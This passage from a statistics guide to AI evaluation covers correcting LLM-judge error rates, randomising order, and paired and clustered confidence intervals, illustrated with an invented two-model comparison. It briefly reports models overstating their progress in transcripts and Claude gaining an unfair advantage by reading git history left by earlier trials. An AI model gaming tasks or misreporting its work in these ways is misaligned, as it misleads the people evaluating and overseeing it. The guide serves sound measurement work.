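Error here is the average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the single rubric (95% interval 8.1% to 11.5%), 23.5% with subcriteria, 43.6% with the rewritten rubric and 46.9% with the tuned prompt. The single rubric did not have the lowest error on every task. On school essays, GPT-4.1's errors with the original and rewritten rubrics were almost equal, at 13.4% and 13.1%.

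Using stronger models produced the report's main finding, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, which the report attributes to the single rubric. The baselines, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model trained for grading, also used that rubric. The comparison between methods on the same model is better evidence for the simple prompt.

GPT-4.1 with the single rubric also did at least as well as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Its error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology questions, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Only three non-experts graded each set. Dev and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they warn that mistakes in the expert labels may account for some of the remaining error. A team with a newer judge can start from their ranking of methods but still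 has to validate its own judge.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Once evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can estimate how much misconduct lies behind its flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Flags come from real cases that the judge catches and from clean cases that it flags by mistake:

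$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Here *p* is the flagged rate, θ the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

For Model A, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.89, or about 2.2%. About two of its six flags are probably false alarms. For Model B, the corrected rate is −0.01 / 0.89, or about −1.1%, which the evaluators set to zero because a rate can't be negative.

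The value is negative because a judge with a specificity of 0.99 should raise about two false alarms in 200 clean transcripts, and this one raised none. That would happen by chance about 13% of the time. The corrected zero also doesn't prove that B never misbehaves, since 200 scenarios can easily miss a rare behaviour and the judge overlooks one case in ten.

#### Why specificity matters most

When a behaviour is rare, small errors in the judge's estimated specificity change the corrected rate far more than errors in its estimated sensitivity. A's corrected rate stays between 2.1% and 2.6% as sensitivity varies across its interval, from 0.79 to 0.96. As specificity varies across its interval, from 0.964 to 0.997, the corrected rate rises from below zero to 3.0%.

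A judge that seems accurate can still be too imprecise for this purpose. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper as similar or not. On pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 61 of 70 and its specificity was 91 of 94, or 0.968. A misconduct judge with that specificity would flag about six of 200 clean transcripts, as many as the judge flagged for Model A.

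That study also accounts for this uncertainty in its interval by using a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on simulated samples. Each of its 10,000 repetitions drew a new set of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the calibration data, then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For Model A, the interval from the flags alone was 1.4% to 6.4%, which excludes zero. The bootstrap procedure gives roughly 0% to 5.5%, so the six flags could all have been false alarms.

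More human grading can narrow the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the extra labels between positive and negative cases to make the interval as short as possible. For a rare behaviour, most of the extra labels should go to clean transcripts, because specificity contributes most of the uncertainty. With only six flags, though, people can read all six. If they confirm four, the confirmed rate is 2.0%. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 0.90 to allow for missed cases gives 2.2% again, without relying on the judge's specificity.

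The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new transcripts as on the calibration set. This assumption may fail if the misconduct cases added to the calibration set were unusually blatant, which would make sensitivity look too high. It also fails if the judge is more lenient with one model, as it would be if it favoured its own outputs. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, the correction's denominator is only 0.30, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by more than three points.

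### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption of constant error rates. The judge grades every output, people grade a random sample of the same model's outputs, and the evaluators use the sample to estimate how far the judge's average is off:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

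The first term is the rate people found in the sample. The other two are the judge's rates on all outputs and on the sample, and λ sets the judge's weight.

Suppose Model A is run on 2,000 further scenarios, and the judge finds that the model overstated its progress in 30% of them. People check a random 200 of these and find overstatement in 26%, where the judge had found it in 31%. With λ at 1, the estimate is 26 + (30 − 31) = 25%. The one-point reduction corrects for the judge having flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set. With λ at 0, the estimate is 26%, based on people's checks alone. PPI++, a refined version of the method, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero when the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's.

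This method needs a new human-graded sample for each model. By contrast, evaluators can reuse one set of sensitivity and specificity figures for several models if they assume that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Random sampling is also inefficient for rare misconduct, because 50 of A's original transcripts would contain only about one real case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related estimator that first uses the human-graded sample to estimate what human grade each judge score corresponds to.

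### Modelling how graders differ

The methods so far estimate one rate at a time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, instead put all scores from all graders into a single regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a score. In a simplified form:

$$\text{score tendency} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

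The first term is the overall level. The grader term measures how lenient or strict a grader is, and the model term measures how well a model does after the regression adjusts for the grader's leniency or strictness. The last term captures any extra credit a particular grader gives a particular model, so self-preference would appear there. Evaluators can add terms for the task or the length of the answer. A further step converts the result into the scale in use, which can be a pass or fail, a mark from 1 to 10 or, as the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains, a count of mistakes. The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with stated prior assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for every term.

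The regression can also help explain why graders disagree. In one example, human and LLM graders agreed so poorly that Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of graders, was below zero. The regression showed that the human graders consistently gave higher marks. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement had been systematic. An evaluator could respond to systematic disagreement by adjusting the LLM grader's instructions, whereas random disagreement would call for repeated grading or clearer criteria.

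The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such patterns but not how often real judges have them. A regression also can't establish whether the lenient or the strict grader is right unless the evaluators decide whose marks to trust. It needs enough data to estimate each term. With six flags for Model A and none for Model B, the estimate of whether the judge favours B would depend mostly on the prior assumptions. The method is better suited to scores that vary across many transcripts, such as marks for how accurately each model reported its own work.

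## What should be put in random order, and why?

A grader's verdict can depend on what it read just before, and a model's score can depend on the hour when it ran. If such an influence always affects the same model, evaluators will count it as part of the difference between the models. Randomising the order of grading and of model runs means that the influence sometimes helps Model A and at other times helps Model B, so it adds noise instead of a systematic bias. Counterbalancing, which gives each model every position equally often, cancels the influence.

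Evaluators need to consider the order of the answers shown to a grader, the options in a multiple-choice question, the items in a grading session, and the tasks and models across the days of a run.

### Answers side by side

The usual test for position bias is to ask a judge to compare two answers, then ask again with the answers swapped. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the gap between 50% and how often a judge chose the first answer ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less bias, but only one of the three reasoning judges predicted to stay below 5 points did so (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

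A judge's result on one kind of material may not hold for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in that study. In a swap test on summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one.

The share of verdicts that change after a swap is not a pure measure of position bias. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*. The winner changes whenever the judge picks the same position twice, which has the probability

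$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A judge that picks at random (*q* = 0.5) changes its winner half the time when the answers are swapped, without favouring either position. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Gemma changed its winner on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Llama and Qwen changed theirs on fewer than half, so their reversals could be ordinary inconsistency.

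Verdicts that change when the answers are swapped are also less accurate. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where the better answer in each pair is known, the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping didn't change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. So it makes sense to count a changed verdict as a tie.

*AgentLens* (2026) found that order effects were secondary in side-by-side reviews of coding agents, but it checked this using aggregate results, in which opposite changes can cancel out.

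#### A judge that favours the first answer by 10 points

Suppose a judge compares A's and B's answers to the 120 tasks in the invented comparison. Without position bias, it would choose A's answer 55% of the time. The bias raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points for the answer shown first and lowers it by the same amount for the other.

| Order of the answers | Expected share of wins for A |
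|---|---|
| A always first | 65% |
| B always first | 45% |
| Random, with A first in 66 of the 120 pairs | 56% |
| Every pair in both orders | 55% |

With a fixed order, the evaluators' choice of which model comes first determines the winner, and adding tasks doesn't help. With random order, the number of pairs in which A comes first typically differs from 60 by five or six, which moves the result by about 0.9 points. That error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Showing every pair in both orders removes it but doubles the number of judge calls. Putting A first in exactly 60 randomly chosen pairs also cancels the average bias, without the extra calls, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order.

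A program should shuffle the answers separately for each judge and each task, using a random number generator started with a recorded number, the seed. Anyone who has the seed and the same code can regenerate the orders. Evaluators should also save the orders themselves, because a later version of the software may produce different ones from the same seed. After shuffling their eight medical answers, Ansari and colleagues also estimated how much each position shifted an answer's rank and subtracted that amount.

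Counterbalancing can't make a judgment informative if the judge ignored the content of the answers. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 80% of pairs, and prefers A on 75% of the rest, A wins 55% of comparisons after counterbalancing, which is the right direction but makes the preference look much weaker than it is. When *Who Judges Matters* kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders, its measure of preference linked to model family roughly tripled. That figure may be too high, because the judge probably had unusually clear preferences on the remaining pairs.

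### Options in a list

In a multiple-choice question, the tested model itself may favour an option because of its position. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, and counted a question as flipped if the model didn't choose the same option every time. On MMLU, the share of flipped questions ranged from 20% for GPT-4.1 mini to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, it ranged from 6% to 30%.

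Average accuracy can hide these flips, because a new order can turn some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling the options changed average accuracy by less than one point in two models. One fixed order may be good enough for an overall score, but not for a claim about which questions a model can answer.

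A model's answers can flip often even when it has little preference for certain positions. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the positions of the correct option fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its answers still flipped on 53% of questions. They recommend reporting both measures alongside accuracy.

The best remedy for the effect of option order is to ask each question with its answer options in every rotation and average the scores. A majority vote over the rotations also reduces the effect, but it gives the model several attempts at each question, so the result isn't comparable with a score from single attempts. Some options can't be moved freely, such as "All of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng found 78 MMLU questions with an option that refers to the others.

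The order of the scores in a rubric can also bias a grader. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, listed a rubric's five scores in different orders, so that each score appeared in each place equally often. A grader without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Changing only the order of the scores changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

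In that study, scores averaged over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as scores averaged over ten exactly balanced orders. Averaging mainly helped judges with a strong bias, and for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Evaluators can therefore test a few orders on a small sample before running more.

### Items that share a grading session

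To save money, evaluators sometimes put many items into one prompt and ask the judge to score them in sequence. Each score can then depend on the neighbouring items and on the scores already given.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three AI judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. All three were more likely to accept a proposal after rejecting the previous one, so a mediocre proposal does better after a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect extended over the previous three verdicts.

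*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how many grading decisions change when items are assigned to new random batches. Five small open models graded 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. The new batches changed 11% to 22% of their decisions about harmful comments and short student answers, although overall agreement with human labels hardly changed. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed. On an easier task, deciding from review texts whether a product's star rating was high, the small models changed less than 4% of their decisions.

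Reordering a batch and taking a majority vote is a weak remedy, because each item is still graded alongside the same others. After nine reorderings, 52% to 60% of the changed decisions remained. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions to recover most of the extra cost. For the invented comparison, that means a separate call for each of the 400 transcripts.

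#### Latin squares

People can't forget the previous transcript, and some budgets allow only batched grading. A Latin square is a set of orders in which every item takes every position once. A Williams square also makes every item follow every other item exactly once. For four items it can look like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| Order 2 | Q | R | P | S |
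| Order 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| Order 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Evaluators assign the items to the letters at random, run all four orders, and draw a new assignment if they repeat the set. Li and Ding compared the Williams square with plain shuffling in simulations where a judge had to find the best of six items. It raised the success rate by one to three points when the judge treated the first item very differently from the rest, and made no detectable difference otherwise.

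Neither design solves a problem that Li and Ding found in comparisons of groups. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one group. A test of the groups' average acceptance rates found a false difference in 18% of studies with 30 batches and in 55% of studies with 150, when the rate should have been 5%. The average item was more likely to fail than pass, so in the varied group, high quality raised the best items' chances of acceptance more than low quality reduced the worst items' chances, which raised the group's average acceptance rate. A regression with terms for each item, the previous verdict and the batch kept the rate of false differences near 5%.

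This is an error only if the evaluators want to compare quality on the regression's underlying scale. If they care about the acceptance rate itself, the varied group does have the higher rate.

### The calendar of a run

A hosted model's performance can change over a day or a week even when its version doesn't. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and the combined swing covered 14% of the scoring scale. They suggest server load as a cause, since providers may use cheaper settings when demand is high. They tested only one model on one problem.

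Other studies found weaker evidence that outputs depend on the day they are collected. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models every day, recorded slight daily fluctuations for all of them over two weeks in August 2026, with no consistent trend. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) resent identical ranking requests a day later, found that 22 of 100 answers had changed, and at first called this "overnight drift". A follow-up experiment found that repeated answers agreed completely about 80% of the time, both within a day and across days. A difference between Monday's and Tuesday's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the day matters unless evaluators also know how much outputs vary within a day.

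A prompt can change from one day to the next because many open models come with a template that inserts the current date before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six such models on four benchmarks and found that moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items between right and wrong. None of the eleven evaluation packages they examined fixes the date by default. Evaluators can set one date for every call and record it, so they don't need to randomise it.

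#### A on Monday, B on Tuesday

Suppose both models in the invented comparison do four points worse on Tuesday than on Monday because the servers are busier.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Both days equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Model B | 57% | 53% | 55% |

A leads by 11 points when A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, and by 3 points when the days are reversed. Splitting each model's runs equally between the two days gives the 7-point lead reported in the invented table.

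The remedy is to divide the run into short blocks and test both models in each one:

1. Make a block from one task, attempted once by each model. With 120 tasks and five trials, there are 600 blocks.
2. Use a recorded seed to decide which model goes first in each block, and send both requests close together.
3. Shuffle the blocks, so that the five trials of a task fall at different times.
4. If one model hits a rate limit, pause both. Otherwise the delayed model will do more of its work at night, when the servers may be less busy.
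5. Mix the two models' outputs when grading as well, because an LLM judge may also change during the run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) re-scored fixed test items, which it calls canaries, and so noticed when a provider restricted access to one of its judges mid-study.

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) measured an attack on a shared LLM server under different loads. One experiment ran as a single block later in the day than the others, and its baseline was much weaker, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of load from the effect of time of day. They then interleaved three load levels, running them back to back in each of 15 rounds, which would reveal a time trend within each level. But they used the same order in every round, so going first could still have affected a level's results.

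### When the order of tasks can't matter

One task can't affect the next if every task starts with an empty context, the model doesn't learn from its calls, and nothing else carries over. Shuffling the tasks then changes only when each one runs.

Agents often leave something behind, such as files, saved notes, database entries or a used-up quota. Anthropic reported in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier trials. Random order would spread that advantage over different tasks, but the score would still include answers the model had looked up.

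Evaluators should therefore reset the environment before every trial by starting from a saved copy of the machine, clearing the agent's memory, restoring any outside database and issuing fresh accounts. To check the reset, they can run a few tasks both on their own and at the end of a long sequence. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, earlier trials are probably still affecting later ones.

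A full reset between tasks would be wrong for a product that is supposed to remember earlier work. Evaluators instead reset only between sequences of tasks, test each model on several sequences in different orders, and treat each whole sequence as one observation.

### Trials with people

Human participants learn, tire and remember, so researchers can't reset them. In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers assign access to the AI at random, so keen or skilled people can't choose it for themselves.

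*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them. In trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should then randomise in blocks within groups of similar participants. For example, they could divide 40 people into 20 experts and 20 novices, and split each group into blocks of four. In every block, two people chosen at random get the AI and the other two don't, so both conditions have the same number of experts.

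The guidelines also ask researchers to report the seed, the software, who assigned the participants, and how they concealed the assignments. Concealment means that the person enrolling participants can't find out the next assignment, and so can't delay a promising candidate until a place in the AI group comes up. If participants do several tasks, researchers should also check whether task order affects the result.

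Participants usually know whether they have AI help, but graders don't need to know. The guidelines recommend shuffling the outputs before grading, checking whether graders become stricter or more lenient over time, and stating separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts were blinded.

The research organisation METR randomised tasks instead of people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers knew which tasks allowed AI and reported their own working times, so the main outcome wasn't blinded.

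Participants can also distort a trial if they know that tasks will be randomly assigned. METR reported in February 2026 that developers in a follow-up study had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The new data suggested that AI sped up their work, but METR considered the data unreliable because randomisation can balance only the tasks that people submit.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either LLMs or only the internet. Randomising by task instead would have worked badly, because a novice who learns a technique from an LLM on one task still knows it on the next. The novices knew which tools they had, but Hong and colleagues describe the trial as investigator-blinded. About 5% of the LLM group and 7% of the internet group completed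 all the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

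## How precise is a score, and when is a difference between two models real?

In the invented comparison, Model A succeeded in 62% of its trials and Model B in 55%. Whether chance could explain that seven-point lead depends on what the scores are meant to estimate. An interval for benchmark accuracy only has to account for random variation in the trials, while one for generalised accuracy must also account for the random selection of these 120 tasks.

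The argument for treating test items as a sample goes back at least to the psychologist Herbert Clark's paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers would test people on a short list of words, measure how much the results varied between people, and draw a conclusion about language in general. Clark objected that the words were a sample too. Another list might have given another result, and testing more people on the same list couldn't reveal that. Similarly, rerunning an AI benchmark on the same items can't show how much the score would change with different items.

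*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) is the full report behind the definitions of benchmark and generalised accuracy. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks and found wider intervals for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. They also note that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy, so evaluators who use it without choosing a target are in effect targeting generalised accuracy.

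### The standard error of one score

Miller splits a model's score on a task into two parts. One is the success rate that the model would show on that task over endless trials, written *x*. The other is the luck of the particular trial, with variance σ². If a model attempts *n* independent tasks *K* times each, the variance of its average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

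Var(*x*) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model, and 𝔼[σ²] is the average trial variance. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Evaluators don't need to know the two parts separately to estimate it, because the spread of the task averages already contains both:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

For Model A, the standard error is 0.40/√120, or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 62% ± 7.2 points, or 54.8% to 69.2%. The *n* in the formula is the number of tasks. Treating all 600 trials as independent would give an interval of 58% to 66%, which is much too narrow, because five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

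Because each trial is a pass or a failure, we can calculate the task variance and the trial variance from the summary figures. A single trial by Model A has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, which equals Var(*x*) + 𝔼[σ²]. The averages over five trials have a variance of 0.40² = 0.160, which equals Var(*x*) + 𝔼[σ²]/5. Solving these two equations gives a task variance, Var(*x*), of about 0.141 and a trial variance, 𝔼[σ²], of about 0.095.

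Only the variance between trials contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the set of tasks is fixed. Model A's interval on these 120 tasks is therefore 59.5% to 64.5%, and the same calculation for both models puts A's lead between 3.4 and 10.6 points. A is better than B on these tasks, but it is harder to tell whether A is also better on similar ones.

Running more trials per task reduces only the variance that comes from trials. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second trial per question cuts the total variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. Going from five trials per task to unlimited trials would lower Model A's standard error only from 3.7 to 3.4 points. When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first,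 evaluators can remove trial variance completely by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score.

Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the overall scores. That spread can describe only benchmark accuracy, and Wang points out that it is also a crude estimate of trial noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, these estimates had about 500 times the variance of estimates made from results on individual questions.

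#### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove trial noise, although a model then gives nearly the same answer every time. If the questions are true-or-false, the model whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance between questions of 1/12 and a trial variance of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to pass or certain to fail each question. This removes the trial variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4.

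Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the variance when the evaluator runs one trial per question. With many trials, averaging could bring the variance down to 1/12 at the normal temperature, but at the lower temperature it cannot fall below 1/4. The lower temperature can also shift the score itself. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

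Wang found the same pattern in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the main source of noise from trials to questions, but the total noise stayed about the same.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If the two models had attempted different tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of the two scores' variances. The standard error of the difference would be √(3.65² + 3.65²), or about 5.2 points, and A's lead would have a 95% interval of −3.1 to 17.1 points. That interval includes zero, so the evaluators couldn't rule out that the models are equally good.

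But A and B attempted the same tasks, and largely the same tasks are hard for both. If the evaluators happened to draw many hard ones, both scores suffered and the difference between them hardly moved. A paired analysis takes the difference on each task first and then works out how much those differences vary:

$$\text{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

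The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, here 0.6 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.096. The variance of the paired difference is therefore 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.192 = 0.128. Its standard error is √(0.128/120), or 3.3 points, and the interval is now 0.6 to 13.4 points, which excludes zero.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' question scores are correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. At 0.3, the interval for the difference between A and B would run from −1.5 to 15.5 points, which includes zero, so pairing alone wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

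Wang used more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure how much pairing and repeated trials help. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, a typical pair without pairing needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated trials lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Doing both helps this much because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, and averaging reduces the trial noise that makes up most of the rest.

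Pairing requires each model's result on each task, but many publications give only the overall percentages. Wang's rule of thumb for these cases is that, with one trial per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where both models score near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. For A and B, the rule would give 4.4 points for a single trial per task, and the full calculation gives 4.9. Wang checked the rule only on benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, and the calculation ignores clustering.

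### Tasks that share a source

The paired interval treats the 120 tasks as independent draws, but the evaluators drew 30 families of four. If the tasks in a family all require a trick that A can perform and B can't, A gains on all four. Because of this clustering, each extra task in a family adds less information than a task from a new family.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by also counting how the differences on tasks in the same family move together:

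$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{ic} - \bar{d})(d_{jc} - \bar{d})}$$

Here *d* with subscripts *ic* is the difference between A and B on task *i* of family *c*, and *d̄* is the average difference. When *i* and *j* are the same task, the product is that task's own contribution to the variance. When they are different tasks in one family, the product is positive on average if the family tends to favour one model. If all families have *m* tasks and the differences within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

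$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the correlation within families is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 120 tasks give about as much information about the difference as 75 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.3 to 4.1 points, and the interval becomes −1.1 to 15.1.

| Analysis of A's 7-point lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, tasks independent | 5.2 | −3.1 to 17.1 |
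| Paired, tasks independent | 3.3 | 0.6 to 13.4 |
| Paired, tasks in families | 4.1 | −1.1 to 15.1 |

The verdict changes twice although the data stay the same. Pairing removes uncertainty about whether the sampled tasks were hard for both models, which doesn't affect the comparison. Clustering then adds uncertainty about whether the 30 families happened to suit A, which does affect the comparison but is missing from the paired calculation. The last row is the one to report, because it accounts for both models attempting the same tasks and for those tasks coming in families. It doesn't show that the models are equal, either. A could be anywhere from one point worse than B to fifteen points better, and most of that range favours A.

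An analyst who tried all three could report only the second and have a publishable result, so it is better to write down the method before seeing the scores. The clusters should reflect how the tasks were chosen for the benchmark. Anthropic recommends clustering by the unit that the evaluators sampled separately, such as the passage in a reading test.

Miller measured how much accounting for clustering changes the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. Reducing the clustered standard error to 0.44 would take about nine times as many passages. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the standard errors were 1.62 and 0.86. On the reading test RACE-H they were only 0.51 and 0.46, so the size of the correction is hard to guess from the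 type of benchmark.

These ratios describe single scores and don't apply directly to comparisons between models. A passage that is hard for both models produces strong clustering in each model's scores but little in the differences between them. Evaluators who compare models need to measure the correlation of the differences.

### How many task families would settle it?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. If A's true lead over B were exactly seven points, a test with 30 families would give a significant result only about 40% of the time. The true lead would have to be 11.6 points for the test to reach the usual target of 80% power.

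Miller's sample-size formula, in simplified form, is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluators want to detect, and *V* is the variance of the difference on one task, including the factor for clustering. The two *z* values are 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. For A and B, *V* is 0.128 × 1.6 = 0.205. To detect a seven-point difference, the evaluators need 7.85 × 0.205 / 0.0049, or about 328 tasks in 82 families. To detect a three-point difference, they need about 447 families.

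They could use fewer families if they ran more trials, or the reverse.

| Trials per task | Families needed | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 588 |
| 2 | 107 | 856 |
| 5 | 82 | 1,640 |
| 20 | 70 | 5,600 |

Running more trials per task reduces the number of tasks that need to be written, but it requires more model calls. Five trials per task may be worthwhile if experts need a day to write each task, but one trial on each of many tasks is better if every trial is an eight-hour agent run. More trials can't fully replace more task families, because even unlimited trials on the existing 120 tasks would leave an interval of about −0.2 to 14.2 points.

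The seven points in this calculation should be a difference, chosen beforehand, that would matter to someone. They should not be the observed lead, because a lead that attracts attention is probably due partly to luck. Adding families a few at a time and stopping once the interval excludes zero pushes the false-positive rate above 5%, because every extra look is another chance for a false positive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding trials until the interval reaches a width set in advance, which is safer because the stopping point depends on the precision and not on which model is ahead.

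In Miller's own example, which has less noisy scores and no clustering, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Many benchmarks for advanced skills are much smaller, such as MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. The same sample-size arithmetic applies to hard tasks once models pass some and fail others. Wang accepts, for extreme cases, the defence that small benchmarks are enough because nobody passes a really hard task by luck, since a model that solved a famous open problem would need no second success. But on tasks that hard, nearly every result is a failure, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will have to yield more information than a pass or a failure.

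### Which method, when tasks are few?

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, argue that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The alternatives also require assumptions.

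| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Enough independent tasks, or families, for the average to follow a bell curve |
| Wilson interval | Independent pass-or-fail scores for one model |
| Bonett–Price interval | Independent tasks with a pass or failure from each of two models |
| Bootstrap | A sample varied enough to stand in for the population, resampled the way the tasks came in |
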